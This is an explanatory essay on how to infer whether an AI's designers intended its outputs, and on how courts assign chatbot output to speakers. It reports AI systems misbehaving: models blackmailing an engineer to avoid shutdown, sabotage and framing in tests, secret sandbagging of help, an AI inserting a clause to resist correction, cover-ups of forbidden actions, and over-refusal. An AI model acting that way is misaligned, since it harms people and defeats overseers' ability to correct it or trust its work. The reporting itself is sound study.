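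Evidence of purpose would have to come from people: an instruction to staff, training examples that somebody wrote to produce the effect, or a test result that somebody saw and approved. If discovery turned up an instruction to discredit Google's critics, that document would be enough to make Starbuck's case. The confession Gemini generated would add very little to such a document and can't substitute for one.

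Starbuck has a better argument that doesn't rely on the confession. His lawyers wrote to Google on 31 July and 12 August 2025, before any of the 22 statements. Adams notes that those letters may have identified the same falsehoods, and that the people responsible may have read them and failed to act although they could. That could be evidence of actual malice even if nobody at Google meant Gemini to produce falsehoods about him. The Volokh Conspiracy also singles out the claim that Google knew and carried on as a possible basis for liability.

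## Finding out what the designers did intend

Robby Starbuck's lawyers can get documents from Google through a court. Most people who want to know why a system produced an output have to rely on weaker evidence. Suppose Lucie asks the chatbot on her bank's website about a proposal to cap mortgage interest rates, and it argues against the cap. She tries other political questions, finds that it usually sides with the party that opposes the cap, and suspects that somebody at the bank ordered this.

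We can put invented numbers on her suspicion. Suppose that, before anyone looks at the answers, there is a 10% chance that the bank ordered a slant. If it did, the chatbot would have an 80% chance of showing a pattern like this one. If it didn't, the chance would be 40%, because chatbots can pick up a slant in several ways that nobody ordered. A written instruction to favour the party would be much stronger evidence. Suppose a search of the bank's files would find one 50% of the time if the bank had ordered the slant, and 1% of the time if it hadn't (somebody might have drafted an instruction that the bank never adopted, for example). The table applies these figures to 10,000 chatbots like the bank's.

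| Chatbots | Bank ordered a slant | Bank didn't | Chance that the bank ordered it |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10% |
| Those that show the pattern | 800 | 3,600 | 18% |
| Those that show the pattern, where a search finds an instruction | 400 | 36 | 92% |
| Those that show the pattern, where a search finds nothing | 400 | 3,564 | 10% |

Lucie starts with odds of 1 to 9 that the bank ordered the pattern. The pattern is twice as likely if the bank ordered it, which raises the odds to 2 to 9. An instruction is fifty times as likely to turn up if the bank ordered it, so finding one would raise the odds to 100 to 9. If the search finds nothing, the odds return to 1 to 9.

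Asking the chatbot another 500 questions would hardly help her. She would become surer that the slant exists, but the calculation already assumes that it does, and a slant from the training data could be just as consistent as one the bank ordered. The result also depends heavily on her starting estimate. Someone who began at 1% would reach only about 50% after seeing both the pattern and the instruction.

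### Which sources bear on intent

A source is good evidence that the designers wanted an output if the source would be much less likely to exist if they had not wanted it. The best sources are therefore internal documents that discuss the output and date from before it. Examples are an email ordering the slant and a test report that describes the slant and has a manager's approval. Messages written after a scandal are weaker evidence because their writers know what outsiders hope to read.

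A system prompt is text that a company places ahead of every conversation, and the model processes it along with the user's messages. The bank's prompt might contain a plain English order to oppose the cap, but an investigator would still have to find out who wrote the prompt and whether it was in force when the chatbot gave the answer. Either the bank or the firm that supplied the chatbot might have written it, so a prompt can also help to separate a deployer's aims from those of the original designers.

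The instructions behind the training examples are less direct, since they affect an output only through what the model learns. People, and now language models too, follow such instructions when they write or rate sample answers. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) published several instructions that Anthropic had given a model in its experiments. One described the model as deeply committed to honesty. Another included the sentence "You stop at nothing to achieve your goals". The researchers put this second instruction in front of exemplary answers during training because the combination reduced bad behaviour more. Someone who saw only the instruction might think that Anthropic wanted a ruthless chatbot.

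A written instruction may not come from a person. Lundqvist (2026), in *Ryan Lundqvist's Shortform*, describes using Claude Opus 5.5 to write prompts for generating training documents. The documents were supposed to make it believable that an AI would accept correction even in extreme cases. Claude added a clause Lundqvist had not requested, which allowed a model to decline changes it found abhorrent. This is one user's anecdote, but anyone who later read those prompts would naturally have assumed the clause was Lundqvist's idea.

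Companies also publish specifications of how their models should behave, such as Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec. These are good evidence of general aims but rarely show whether anyone wanted a particular output, and a company writing for the public has a motive to leave out anything embarrassing. An unflattering statement therefore deserves more weight than a flattering one. Willison (2026) discusses an example from the system card for Claude Fable and Mythos, which describes the models and their safeguards. In it, Anthropic disclosed that the models would identify requests "targeting frontier LLM development" and make their help less effective without notifying the user. Users could hardly have discovered this from the outputs, because a deliberately weakened answer looks like any other weak answer. After an outcry, Anthropic apologised and said it would make the safeguard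 visible.

Designers choose a training target deliberately, but they may not intend the consequences, as with the hospital program that predicted cost. If Lucie's bank switched its loan model from predicting default to predicting costly default, we could infer that the bank cared more about losses than about default as such, but not that it wanted to refuse the 100 people who had only late payments.

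Repeated patterns in outputs are usually the weakest evidence of what the designers intended, but they can help researchers decide which documents to look for. A few patterns are much stronger evidence than Lucie's. A slant that appears overnight, or that turns up in answers to unrelated questions, is hard to explain by the model's training text.

### Why aims and behaviour come apart

Designers can write a sincere specification and still build a model that doesn't follow it. In 2025, Anthropic published tests in which models from several companies faced fictional ethical dilemmas. Some of the models, including Anthropic's Claude 4 models, blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, although nobody at Anthropic had wanted Claude to do this.

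Kutasov and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, considered three explanations. The training in good behaviour might have rewarded blackmail by accident, or training for other purposes might have had a bad side effect. The third, which they now think is largely correct, was that the safety training had a gap. Nearly all of it was ordinary chats, but in the tests the model was working as an agent with tools such as email. In that unfamiliar setting, it relied on what it had learned from ordinary text, probably including science fiction about dangerous machines. In a related test, the model behaved worse when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, which is one piece of evidence for this explanation.

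To see what would close the gap, the researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 further on various sets of examples. They then measured how often it misbehaved in three tests where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

| Further training | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaves well (30 million tokens) | 15% |
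| Similar dilemmas in which it also reasons about ethics (about 29 million tokens) | about 3% |
| More of the same (about 85 million tokens) | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma themselves (3 million tokens) | about 1% |

The 15% is the most surprising figure, because the roughly 10,000 training examples showed an assistant turning down temptations very like those in the tests, yet they removed only about a third of the misbehaviour. Showing a model what to do was much less effective than also showing it why. For the advice examples, a model rewrote each answer while consulting the relevant part of the constitution. When the researchers left out that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

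Training on near copies of the tests improved the test results but not the results of a separate automated audit, which looked for misbehaviour in other situations. Training on the advice examples improved both. An outsider who saw only good test results could therefore have concluded that Anthropic had achieved its aim when it had mostly removed one symptom.

A model can also fail to reflect its designers' aims because of the tools they use to train it. Anthropic's training relies partly on a preference model, a network that scores answers to estimate what people would prefer. When Kutasov and colleagues used its scores to choose the example answers, the results were worse than the 15% in the table. They think the preference model was poor at judging proper behaviour in these dilemmas. A model rewarded according to such scores learns to give answers that score well, even when the constitution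 requires something else.

Specifications still affect how models behave. In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs behaving admirably, and its rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. Even after training on its makers' principles, the model sometimes violated them. Anthropic has applied these methods to its released models since Claude Opus 4.5. Those models never misbehaved in these tests, though Kutasov and colleagues caution that they might in untested situations.

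Other researchers have had less success. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports training one version of a model on documents about well-behaved AIs and another on documents about badly behaved ones. The two versions scored about the same in realistic chat and agent tests. Anthropic's models don't always behave as intended either. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote in December that Claude and other AI systems had directed cyber exploits at real people and systems and had tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Lindsey's team aims, among other things, to anticipate how training will shape the alignment of future models, meaning how well their behaviour matches what their designers intend. Designers need this research because they can't count on a model turning out as they specified.

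So Lucie can't infer from a bad answer that the bank wanted it. The bank also can't dismiss her complaint by producing a specification that requires political balance. That document would be some evidence that nobody ordered a slant, but almost no evidence that the chatbot lacks one.

### Comparing models from different makers

If designers' views shape their models, then models from makers with different views should differ in matching ways. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, looked for such differences in 19 models from the United States, China, Russia, Europe and the Middle East. They avoided asking for political opinions directly, because models answer such questions inconsistently. Their method was as follows:

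1. Ask the model to describe a person, as an ordinary user might ("Tell me about Edward Snowden").
2. Show the description to the same model in a new conversation and ask what its writer probably thinks of the person, on a five-point scale from "very negative" to "very positive".
3. Repeat this for 3,991 politically relevant people, in each of the six official languages of the United Nations that the model supports.
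4. Average the ratings by political position, using 61 tags for matters such as environmentalism and the free market.

The largest difference ran from progressive pluralism to conservative nationalism and accounted for 54.7% of the variation in these averages. Both the question's language and the developer's region mattered. American models answering in English were more favourable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists. Chinese models answering in Chinese were mostly more favourable to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. Among American models in English, Google's Gemini was more favourable to people with progressive tags, and xAI's Grok to people associated with national sovereignty and centralised authority.

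The study's title suggests a cause that the method can't establish. Comparing Chinese models in Chinese with American models in English changes both the maker and the language. Comparing models in a single language avoids that problem, and Buyl and colleagues reasonably infer from the remaining differences that design choices matter. But those choices include which texts to train on, and a company might choose texts because they are cheap or plentiful, without considering politics. Each model also graded its own descriptions, so some of the measured difference between two models could come from how they grade. Buyl and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't try to identify causes, because most makers disclose too little about how they build their models.

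The results for American companies also don't quite fit the title. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models were close to xAI's, while Meta's were closer to Google's. Few people would have guessed this grouping from what the companies' leaders say about politics.

Teuken, a German model, shows the best match between its makers' aim and the pattern in its outputs. They designed it to reflect European values better than English-centred models do, and in French and Spanish it was a clear outlier on the progressive side. But we know about the aim because they announced it.

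Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, show how a slant can arise without the designers wanting it. They searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training language models, for passages that matched articles scripted or curated by the Chinese state. Over 3.1 million documents contained matches, which is only 1.64% of the total but about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share with matches ranged from about 3% to 24%, depending on the keyword. Commercial models had apparently learned from similar text. Given the first ten words of a distinctive phrase from state media, they supplied the other ten between 3% and almost 10% of the time.

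The researchers then tested whether such text changes a model's answers. They took Llama 2, an open-weight model with little Chinese in its training data, and trained copies of it further on different sets of Chinese texts: news articles that the government had scripted, unscripted articles from state-controlled media on the same topics and dates, or a random sample of other Chinese web pages. All the copies then got the same fine-tuning in English. A copy trained on just 6,400 scripted articles gave answers in Chinese that were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. The other texts had weaker effects. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes, whereas the copy trained on scripted news rejected the idea and referred to a "people's democracy".

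This experiment supports a causal claim much better than a comparison between companies does, because the researchers changed only the texts. It also helps explain why OpenAI's GPT-3.5 was more favourable towards China when Waight and colleagues asked their questions in Chinese instead of English. The political opinions of people in San Francisco are an implausible explanation for that difference. In a wider study of 37 countries, models described a government more favourably in its country's own language where the state had more control over the media. The researchers point out that this result is only a correlation, and they believe that the influence has so far been unintentional.

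Somebody did intend the original articles to persuade people, so a chatbot's slant can come from a deliberate message that its designers had no part in and may not know about. If Lucie's bank had fine-tuned its chatbot on financial newspapers, their editors' opposition to the interest cap could reach her the same way.

Neither study isolates what designers want. To do that, researchers would have to keep the model and its training data the same and change only the designers' instructions. Something close to this happened at xAI in May 2025.

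### Grok's digressions and Gemini's soldiers

That month, Grok, the chatbot that xAI runs on the social network X, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about other things. Training data could explain a biased answer to a question about South Africa, but it can hardly explain why a chatbot would suddenly start raising the subject with people who hadn't asked about it. The replies alone were therefore strong evidence that somebody had recently given Grok an instruction on this topic. Readers couldn't tell from them who had done so, and the replies were much weaker evidence that xAI as a company held the view or had approved the change.

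xAI soon confirmed that there had been an instruction. According to its statement, quoted by IT-Online, someone had made an unauthorised modification to Grok's prompt on 14 May that "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic", in violation of the company's policies and values. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* adds that whoever did it had got around xAI's review process, and that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February. As *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* reports, the company didn't disclose who had made the change or how.

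In Lucie's calculation, finding a written instruction raised to 92% the chance that the bank had ordered the slant. The Grok case shows that this inference depends on whose instruction it is. xAI's disclosure made it nearly certain that someone had ordered the replies, but if the company's account is true, the disclosure is also evidence that the company had not. Outsiders have to take xAI's word for that, and it would want to blame a rogue employee whether or not there was one. The employee's name and the review system's records would be better evidence. xAI began publishing Grok's prompts so that the public could examine later changes.

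Grok's replies couldn't settle the matter, for the same reasons that Gemini's confession couldn't. According to one reply, Grok had been instructed to accept the "white genocide" narrative as real, but according to another, which eWeek quotes, no one had programmed it to promote such ideas.

Attributing everything Grok produced that week to the instruction would also be a mistake, because an order to give a specific response on one subject doesn't explain a reply on another. Grok questioned the historical consensus on how many people died in the Holocaust, and The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) notes that xAI hadn't clarified whether the modified prompt was responsible.

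MobileSyrup reports that in February 2024, Google's Gemini produced racially diverse groups when users asked for pictures of German soldiers from the Nazi era, and added non-white people to pictures of America's Founding Fathers. Google paused the generation of images of people about three weeks after launching the feature.

Gemini's pictures of diverse Nazi soldiers were, on their own, good evidence that Google had done something to make it show a variety of people, since a model is unlikely to have learned from historical photographs that the German army was diverse. But they were weak evidence that Google wanted to rewrite history, because it's hard to think of any political aim, progressive or otherwise, that such pictures would serve. An output that would embarrass its designers whatever their politics is more likely to be a side effect than something they meant to say.

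In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, explained that Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people when someone asked for, say, football players or a person walking a dog, because its users come from all over the world. The tuning failed to account for requests where a range was clearly wrong. Gemini had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests. "This wasn't what we intended", Raghavan wrote. In terms of the four questions about an output, Google had chosen the aim of showing a range of people, but had not chosen the pictures Gemini produced.

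Waight and colleagues cite both Gemini and Grok as examples of developers' direct control over their models. This fairly describes how the outputs came about, since somebody intervened in both systems. But whoever changed Grok's prompt apparently got the response they had asked for, at least on the topic, while Google got pictures it had to withdraw.

Raghavan had an obvious motive to deny that Google wanted the pictures, so his denial needs support. In a note to staff, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called the biased responses "completely unacceptable" and wrote that "we got it wrong" (NPR report, carried by Michigan Public, 2024). But Pichai wrote the note after the public controversy and must have known that it could leak. The details of Raghavan's explanation are more persuasive. A general push for variety would produce this kind of error in historical pictures even if nobody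 at Google had a view about the German army.

Records from before the launch would be better evidence than either statement. If testers had shown managers the pictures of diverse soldiers and the managers had approved them, Google's account would be false. If nobody had tested a historical request, the company would have been careless, but the pictures would still not have expressed its opinion.

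## How courts decide whose words an output is

Commentators can leave open whether Google meant anything by Gemini's pictures. Courts have less freedom, because somebody's money or liberty usually depends on the answer, but their questions are narrower. A judge may have to decide whether a government that restricts a chatbot is restricting anybody's speech, whether a company must pay for a false sentence its chatbot produced, or whether a program's output at a trial is the statement of a person the other side may question. Each question has its own test, so a court can hold a company liable for a sentence that would not count as anybody's statement under a different test.

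### Free speech and the missing speaker

The First Amendment to the United States Constitution forbids the government from abridging "the freedom of speech". If a law restricts protected speech because of its content, courts usually apply strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show a compelling reason for the law and a close fit between that reason and the restriction. Courts apply a milder test to rules that burden speech only indirectly, such as limits on loudspeakers. Companies also rely on the amendment when someone sues them over words.

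Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, a chatbot company, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, took his own life. He had spent months in conversation with one of the company's characters. The company asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the First Amendment gave its users a right to receive the character's words. It didn't claim the words as its own. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Eric Goldman sees an advantage in this approach, because the company avoided saying who had produced the words and could still deny being a publisher if somebody later sued it for defamation.

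In her order of 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida accepted half of the company's argument. She let the company assert its users' rights, as the Supreme Court had once let a beer vendor assert the rights of young men who wanted to buy beer. But at that stage of the case she was "not prepared to hold" that the chatbot's output was speech. The company had compared its chatbot to video games and social media, which the First Amendment protects, without explaining how they were alike. In Conway's view, the chatbot had to be expressive like them, meaning that it had to communicate some idea or message, even an unclear one.

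Garcia's lawyers argued for a stricter test, under which a speaker must intend to convey a particular message, and said that a language model has no intentions, according to the National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case*. Conway agreed with the company that this requirement applies to conduct, such as burning a flag, and not to words. So she didn't require Grice's communicative intent, but she still looked for a person who had made an expressive choice.

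She took that idea from Justice Amy Coney Barrett's separate opinion in Moody v. NetChoice (2024), a Supreme Court case about how social media companies moderate posts. Barrett reasoned that if a platform's owners write an algorithm to remove posts that support a certain position, the algorithm carries out their decision to exclude that message. But she asked whether a human being has made an expressive choice if the owners tell a language model to remove whatever is "hateful" and let the model determine what that covers. Conway thought Character Technologies' chatbot was more like the second case. Barrett had left that question open, and her opinion doesn't bind other courts.

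Goldman finds the order baffling, arguing that "speech" means stringing words together and that the only real question was who had strung them. But that definition can't settle whether a restriction on a chatbot restricts a speaker. The chatbot's sentences are English, but so is a sentence that ants happen to trace in the sand, and a law against raking the sand wouldn't restrict the ants' speech or anybody else's.

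Conway let most of Garcia's claims continue. She treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, such as missing age checks, but not for claims about ideas expressed in it. That distinction lets a court consider liability without deciding whose words the output is, but it is hard to maintain. *The Listener's First Amendment* (Dobson Santiago, 2026) gives the example of a chatbot built to hold a lonely teenager's attention with intimate, manipulative language. The defect is in what the chatbot outputs, so prohibiting the design comes close to prohibiting the words themselves.

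Conway declined to send the speech question to an appeals court, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. The parties settled in January 2026, so no higher court has reviewed her view, which she had offered only provisionally.

### Three arguments that nobody is speaking

Salib (2024), in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*, reaches a firmer conclusion by elimination. An AI system has no constitutional rights, so its output can't be its own protected speech. A company's speech rights derive from those of the people in it, so it can't claim protection for words that none of them has spoken. The only remaining possible speakers are the system's makers and its users.

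Salib contrasts the makers of a general chatbot with the creator of *Papers, Please*, a video game in which the player is a border officer in a totalitarian state. The game's creator may let the program generate some encounters at random, but will make sure that none portrays the regime as humane and wise, because the game has a message. The chatbot's makers want it to be able to produce nearly any message. GPT-4 can describe the mating habits of the western corn rootworm, though probably nobody at OpenAI has anything to say about them. Training a model to have good values doesn't turn its outputs into its makers' messages either. A mother who dislikes Aunt Jennifer may teach her child to be kind, and the child may then say "I love Aunt Jennifer" without expressing the mother's view.

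Salib argues that the users aren't speaking either, because they want something they haven't thought of. If Amber asks Betty for a haiku about fettuccine alfredo, the haiku is Betty's speech. It becomes Amber's only if she adopts it, for instance by chanting it in the street.

The argument works well for the rootworm example but is weaker when somebody has intervened to produce a particular message. Salib thinks training can't confine a general model to one message, which seems right. But whoever changed Grok's prompt in May 2025 got it to bring up a chosen subject in unrelated conversations without confining it to one message. A court that agreed with Salib about most of Grok's output could still treat those replies as somebody's speech.

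In *Speech Certainty* (2025), Mackenzie Austin and Max Levy propose a different test, that speakers must know what they are saying when they say it. The programmer who wrote "Your card has expired" passes. So do the designers of the four-group loan model, who can list its four possible figures in advance, but a chatbot's designers fail. The test restates the argument from ignorance. Its advantage is that a judge can apply it without investigating anyone's purposes, but it also seems to exclude much older programs. Joseph Weizenbaum wrote every rule in ELIZA, but he couldn't know everything it would output because its replies often quoted the user.

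Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison (2025), in *Intentionally Unintentional*, agree with this requirement and add that a human being must intend to communicate. The First Amendment protects a black armband worn to protest against a war, but not a scrap of black cloth on a factory floor. American courts have also protected computer code, which Atkinson and colleagues explain by programmers' intent to communicate with other programmers through it. They conclude that virtually none of a general-purpose model's output is protected, because nobody intends the model to convey any particular message. But they allow that protection becomes more likely the more developers direct a model towards a particular output.

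They also point out that the companies disown the outputs. A Google help page, for example, warns that Gemini's suggestions don't represent Google's views. It would be odd for Google to claim the same suggestions as its speech whenever a government tried to restrict them.

### Choices by makers, and the interests of readers

Several organisations sent Conway briefs on whether chatbot output is speech. *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2025), from the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), argues that people make expressive choices throughout a chatbot's development. They select the training texts, write a specification and tell raters which answers to prefer. A company could instruct its raters to reward criticism of abortion and mark down information about how to get one. The brief says even ELIZA reflected its author's assumptions. Mentioning "my mother"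 prompted questions about other family members, while mentioning "my father" prompted questions about the father.

The brief also answers the argument from ignorance by pointing out that the Supreme Court recognised that cable companies exercise editorial judgement in choosing what to carry, even though they don't control every message on their channels. Austin and Levy could reply that the people on those channels know what they are saying, whereas nobody behind a chatbot knows what it is saying.

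CDT and EFF go too far in another example. Some companies' image tools have rated pictures of women as more sexual than similar pictures of men, and the brief counts the judgements behind these ratings as expressive choices, even if the bias was unconscious. An unconscious bias in the labels may explain the ratings, but it doesn't show that anyone was communicating a message. The brief also cites Grok's digressions as an expressive choice by xAI's programmers. If xAI's account is true, that choice broke the company's own rules, and it is hard to see why the company should get constitutional protection for it.

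Two other briefs show that outside groups were divided. FIRE's *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) asked the appeals court to rule quickly, because early decisions about a new medium influence later ones. Before the order, TLPC, a law clinic at the University of Colorado, had argued that chatbot text comes from statistical methods without human intent, and that copyright law already denies protection to works no human made.

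Eugene Volokh (2024), in *First Amendment Limits on AI Liability*, compares an AI company to a newspaper publisher. A publisher hires reporters and sets procedures without writing the articles, and an AI company selects data and adjusts its models to get reliable answers. But reporters are people who mean what they write, so a publisher has speakers working for it even if it hasn't considered each sentence. Volokh accepts that a chatbot's makers never contemplate some of its output, and he gives more weight to its readers. He took a similar position with Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023).

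The argument from readers' interests applies even if nobody meant the words. Suppose an American state forbade chatbots to criticise a cap on mortgage interest. Lucie would lose access to arguments that might affect her vote, even if neither the bank nor anyone else was making them. Volokh concludes that the usual First Amendment rules should apply to such a law. Salib agrees that readers have an interest in chatbot output, but thinks the Constitution protects that interest less strongly than it protects speaking.

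Supporters of this view rely on cases such as Lamont v. Postmaster General (1965), in which the Supreme Court struck down a law that required people to request foreign "communist political propaganda" before the post office would deliver it. Dobson Santiago notes that the addressees had a claim of their own, even though the foreign governments that sent the material might have had none. The case shows that listeners can have a claim when the speaker has no rights, but it doesn't quite settle whether they have one when there is no speaker, because those governments certainly meant what they wrote. Atkinson and colleagues say that a city can remove a rock from a park even if a visitor finds a profound message in its shape.

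Dobson Santiago replies that a court should ask whether what reached the reader carried meaning, which a judge can tell from the text. The rock case also differs in the state's motive. A state that bans only criticism of an interest cap is trying to keep an idea from people, while a city that clears a park is not. Courts therefore have good reason to examine such a law closely, even if they agree with Salib that nobody is speaking. This reasoning gives much less protection to a company whose chatbot encourages a child to harm himself, since a lawsuit over that needn't be an attempt to suppress an idea.

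Branum (2026), in *If AI Outputs Aren't Speech, Who Has to Prove They're Human?*, raises a practical objection to making protection depend on a human speaker. A campaign volunteer might tell an AI agent to promote a candidate, and weeks later the agent might still be writing and posting its own messages. A court might or might not treat the original instruction as adoption of each post. The court can at least examine logs and question the volunteer, but a platform that has to sort millions of posts can't. Proof that a real person controls an account doesn't show who wrote the text. Branum, who works at CDT, expects platforms to demand proof of identity instead, which would hurt people who speak anonymously. This objection is about the rule's consequences, so it could be sound even if the three arguments against a speaker are correct.

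### Recommendations, and the suits against OpenAI

In August 2026, Judge Edward Davila in San Jose applied reasoning like Conway's to recommendations. Meta, YouTube and TikTok had asked him to block a California law that limits children to an hour a day of personalised feeds unless a parent agrees to more. Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026) quotes his finding that the companies hadn't yet shown that their feeds were expressive. The companies' algorithms use each user's history to predict what will interest them, and he wrote that relying on the algorithms' "number-crunching capabilities is not an expressive judgment".

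Techdirt objects that Davila, like Conway, made too much of a question Barrett had left open. That is a fair complaint about the use of precedent, but the distinction itself fits what is known about predictive systems. A company that ranks well-argued posts above others because it thinks people should read them is expressing its judgement. If it instead sets engagement as the target and lets the data determine the order, it has chosen what to aim for, much as Lucie's bank did, but may have no opinion of the posts.

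Similar disputes continue in the suits against OpenAI. A California court had brought together about a dozen of these by February 2026, according to Dobson Santiago. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general filed separate suits on 14 October. Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more that week on behalf of families and users. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) describes bereaved families in a San Francisco courtroom, waiting to learn whether the law can hold the company responsible.

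In a federal case in Florida, a widow alleges that ChatGPT helped a man plan the shooting at Florida State University in which her husband died. OpenAI asked the court to dismiss her suit, arguing that it couldn't have known what the man planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). She replied that the First Amendment doesn't shield the company either (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). A court could accept or reject OpenAI's first argument without deciding who wrote ChatGPT's replies, because that argument concerns what the company knew and what duty it had.

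### Who pays for a false sentence

Courts have made more progress with false statements, partly because the tests don't require them to find a speaker who meant the words. Walters v. OpenAI began when Frederick Riehl, a journalist, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving a gun-rights foundation. The summary falsely stated that the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling the foundation's money. Riehl worked out within 90 minutes that this was wrong. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation, and in May 2025 a Georgia judge, Tracie Cason, ruled for the company without a trial. Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, sets out her three grounds:

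1. The output had no defamatory meaning in the circumstances. Riehl knew that ChatGPT sometimes produced fiction, had seen OpenAI's warnings, and knew that the lawsuit was more recent than the model's data. A reasonable reader in his position wouldn't have taken the summary as fact without checking it.
2. OpenAI wasn't at fault. Walters offered no evidence of what a careful publisher would have done differently, and Cason held that releasing a product that is known to make mistakes isn't negligent in itself. As a public figure, he would also have had to prove actual malice, and he hadn't challenged an expert's evidence that OpenAI had worked hard to reduce errors.
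3. Walters had no damages to recover. He admitted that he had suffered no loss, and, as the ABA Journal reports, he couldn't get punitive damages because he had never asked for a correction.

None of these grounds depends on whether OpenAI intended to tell Riehl anything about Walters. The first depends on how a reader would reasonably understand the words, the second on the company's care and knowledge, and the third on harm. Actual malice, despite its name, requires knowing that a statement is false or being reckless about whether it is, not wishing to harm anyone.

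The first ground is the most open to dispute. Volokh argued in 2024 that a warning can't protect a company from liability to the person its chatbot defames, because that person never agreed to the warning. A newspaper that calls someone a child molester can't escape liability by adding that the report might be inaccurate. People who repeat a rumour can be liable even if they call it a rumour. And AI companies advertise their models' accuracy, so they can't easily tell a court that everyone knows the output is nonsense.

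Cason's ruling doesn't fully contradict this, since she relied on what Riehl knew as well as on the warnings. An employer who reads a false AI summary about a job applicant may not know that AI can invent lawsuits, and may reject the applicant. Goldman observes that defamation suits over chatbots would be pointless if warnings alone were enough in that case too.

Volokh thinks actual malice becomes much easier to prove once someone has told a company about a particular falsehood and the company takes no reasonable steps to stop its chatbot from repeating it. Starbuck accuses Google of failing to act in this way.

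One rule in American law depends directly on whose information an output is. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online services from being treated as the publisher of information that somebody else provided, which is why people generally can't sue a social network over a user's post. Volokh argues that it doesn't cover a chatbot's false statement, because the program composed the sentence and the company therefore helped to create it. The program's words come from patterns in other people's texts, but human writers also get their words from others. According to Branum, no court has yet decided the point, though the lawmakers who wrote Section 230 have said that it shouldn't cover chatbots.

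### A refund that nobody meant to offer

In Moffatt v. Air Canada (2024), Jake Moffatt needed to fly from Vancouver to Toronto after his grandmother's death and asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the reduction within 90 days. He did, but Air Canada refused because its policy didn't allow applications after travel. The chatbot's answer had linked to a page with the correct policy.

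Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". The tribunal held that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for all the information on the site, whether from a fixed page or a chatbot. It found that Moffatt had no reason to know that one part of the site was more reliable than another, and that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It ordered Air Canada to pay him C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

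Nobody at Air Canada meant to offer this refund, and the company had published the opposite policy. The tribunal asked who had put the chatbot in front of customers, whether that company had been careful, and whether Moffatt had reasonably relied on what he read. It didn't need to find out whether the chatbot was a language model, whether it understood the question, or who had written its answer. The tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts, but its reasoning follows an ordinary rule about careless statements in business.

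Lucie could make a similar argument if the chatbot on her bank's website told her that the bank waived its arrangement fee. She would have to show that she relied on that answer, for example by turning down a cheaper mortgage elsewhere. She would have no such claim against the bank over a general-purpose chatbot's answer, since the bank hadn't offered her that chatbot as a source.

Moffatt and Walters had different outcomes, but they don't conflict. Moffatt believed what he read, acted on it and lost money, whereas Riehl didn't believe the output he got and Walters lost nothing. Air Canada was also a deployer answering questions about its own fares, which customers could expect it to get right, while OpenAI had supplied a general tool with warnings and had no special knowledge of the lawsuit Riehl asked about.

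### Output in the witness box

Suppose Lucie sues the bank in an American court, and the bank's lawyers offer the 40% to prove that she was a bad risk. They would have to consider the rule against hearsay. With many exceptions, this rule keeps out a statement that someone made outside the courtroom if a party offers it to prove that it is true. The rule exists because the person who made the statement may have been lying or mistaken, and the other side can't cross-examine someone who isn't there.

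The federal rules define a statement as a person's assertion, so courts usually hold that a machine's output isn't hearsay. In United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado (2015), a man charged with entering the country illegally claimed that border agents had arrested him on the Mexican side. Prosecutors showed a Google Earth image with a marker on the U.S. side, at the coordinates the agents had recorded. The appeals court explained that a marker placed and labelled by hand would be hearsay, but the program had placed this one automatically, so no person had asserted that the coordinates were at that spot.

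In effect, this rule treats an output as a natural sign, so a judge asks only whether the instrument works. Lucie's file would contain both people's statements and machine outputs. A clerk's note that she paid late is a person's statement, though courts often admit routine business records as an exception. On this view, the 40% is not anyone's statement. The label "High risk" is harder to classify, because a person chose the words and the program only determined when to show them.

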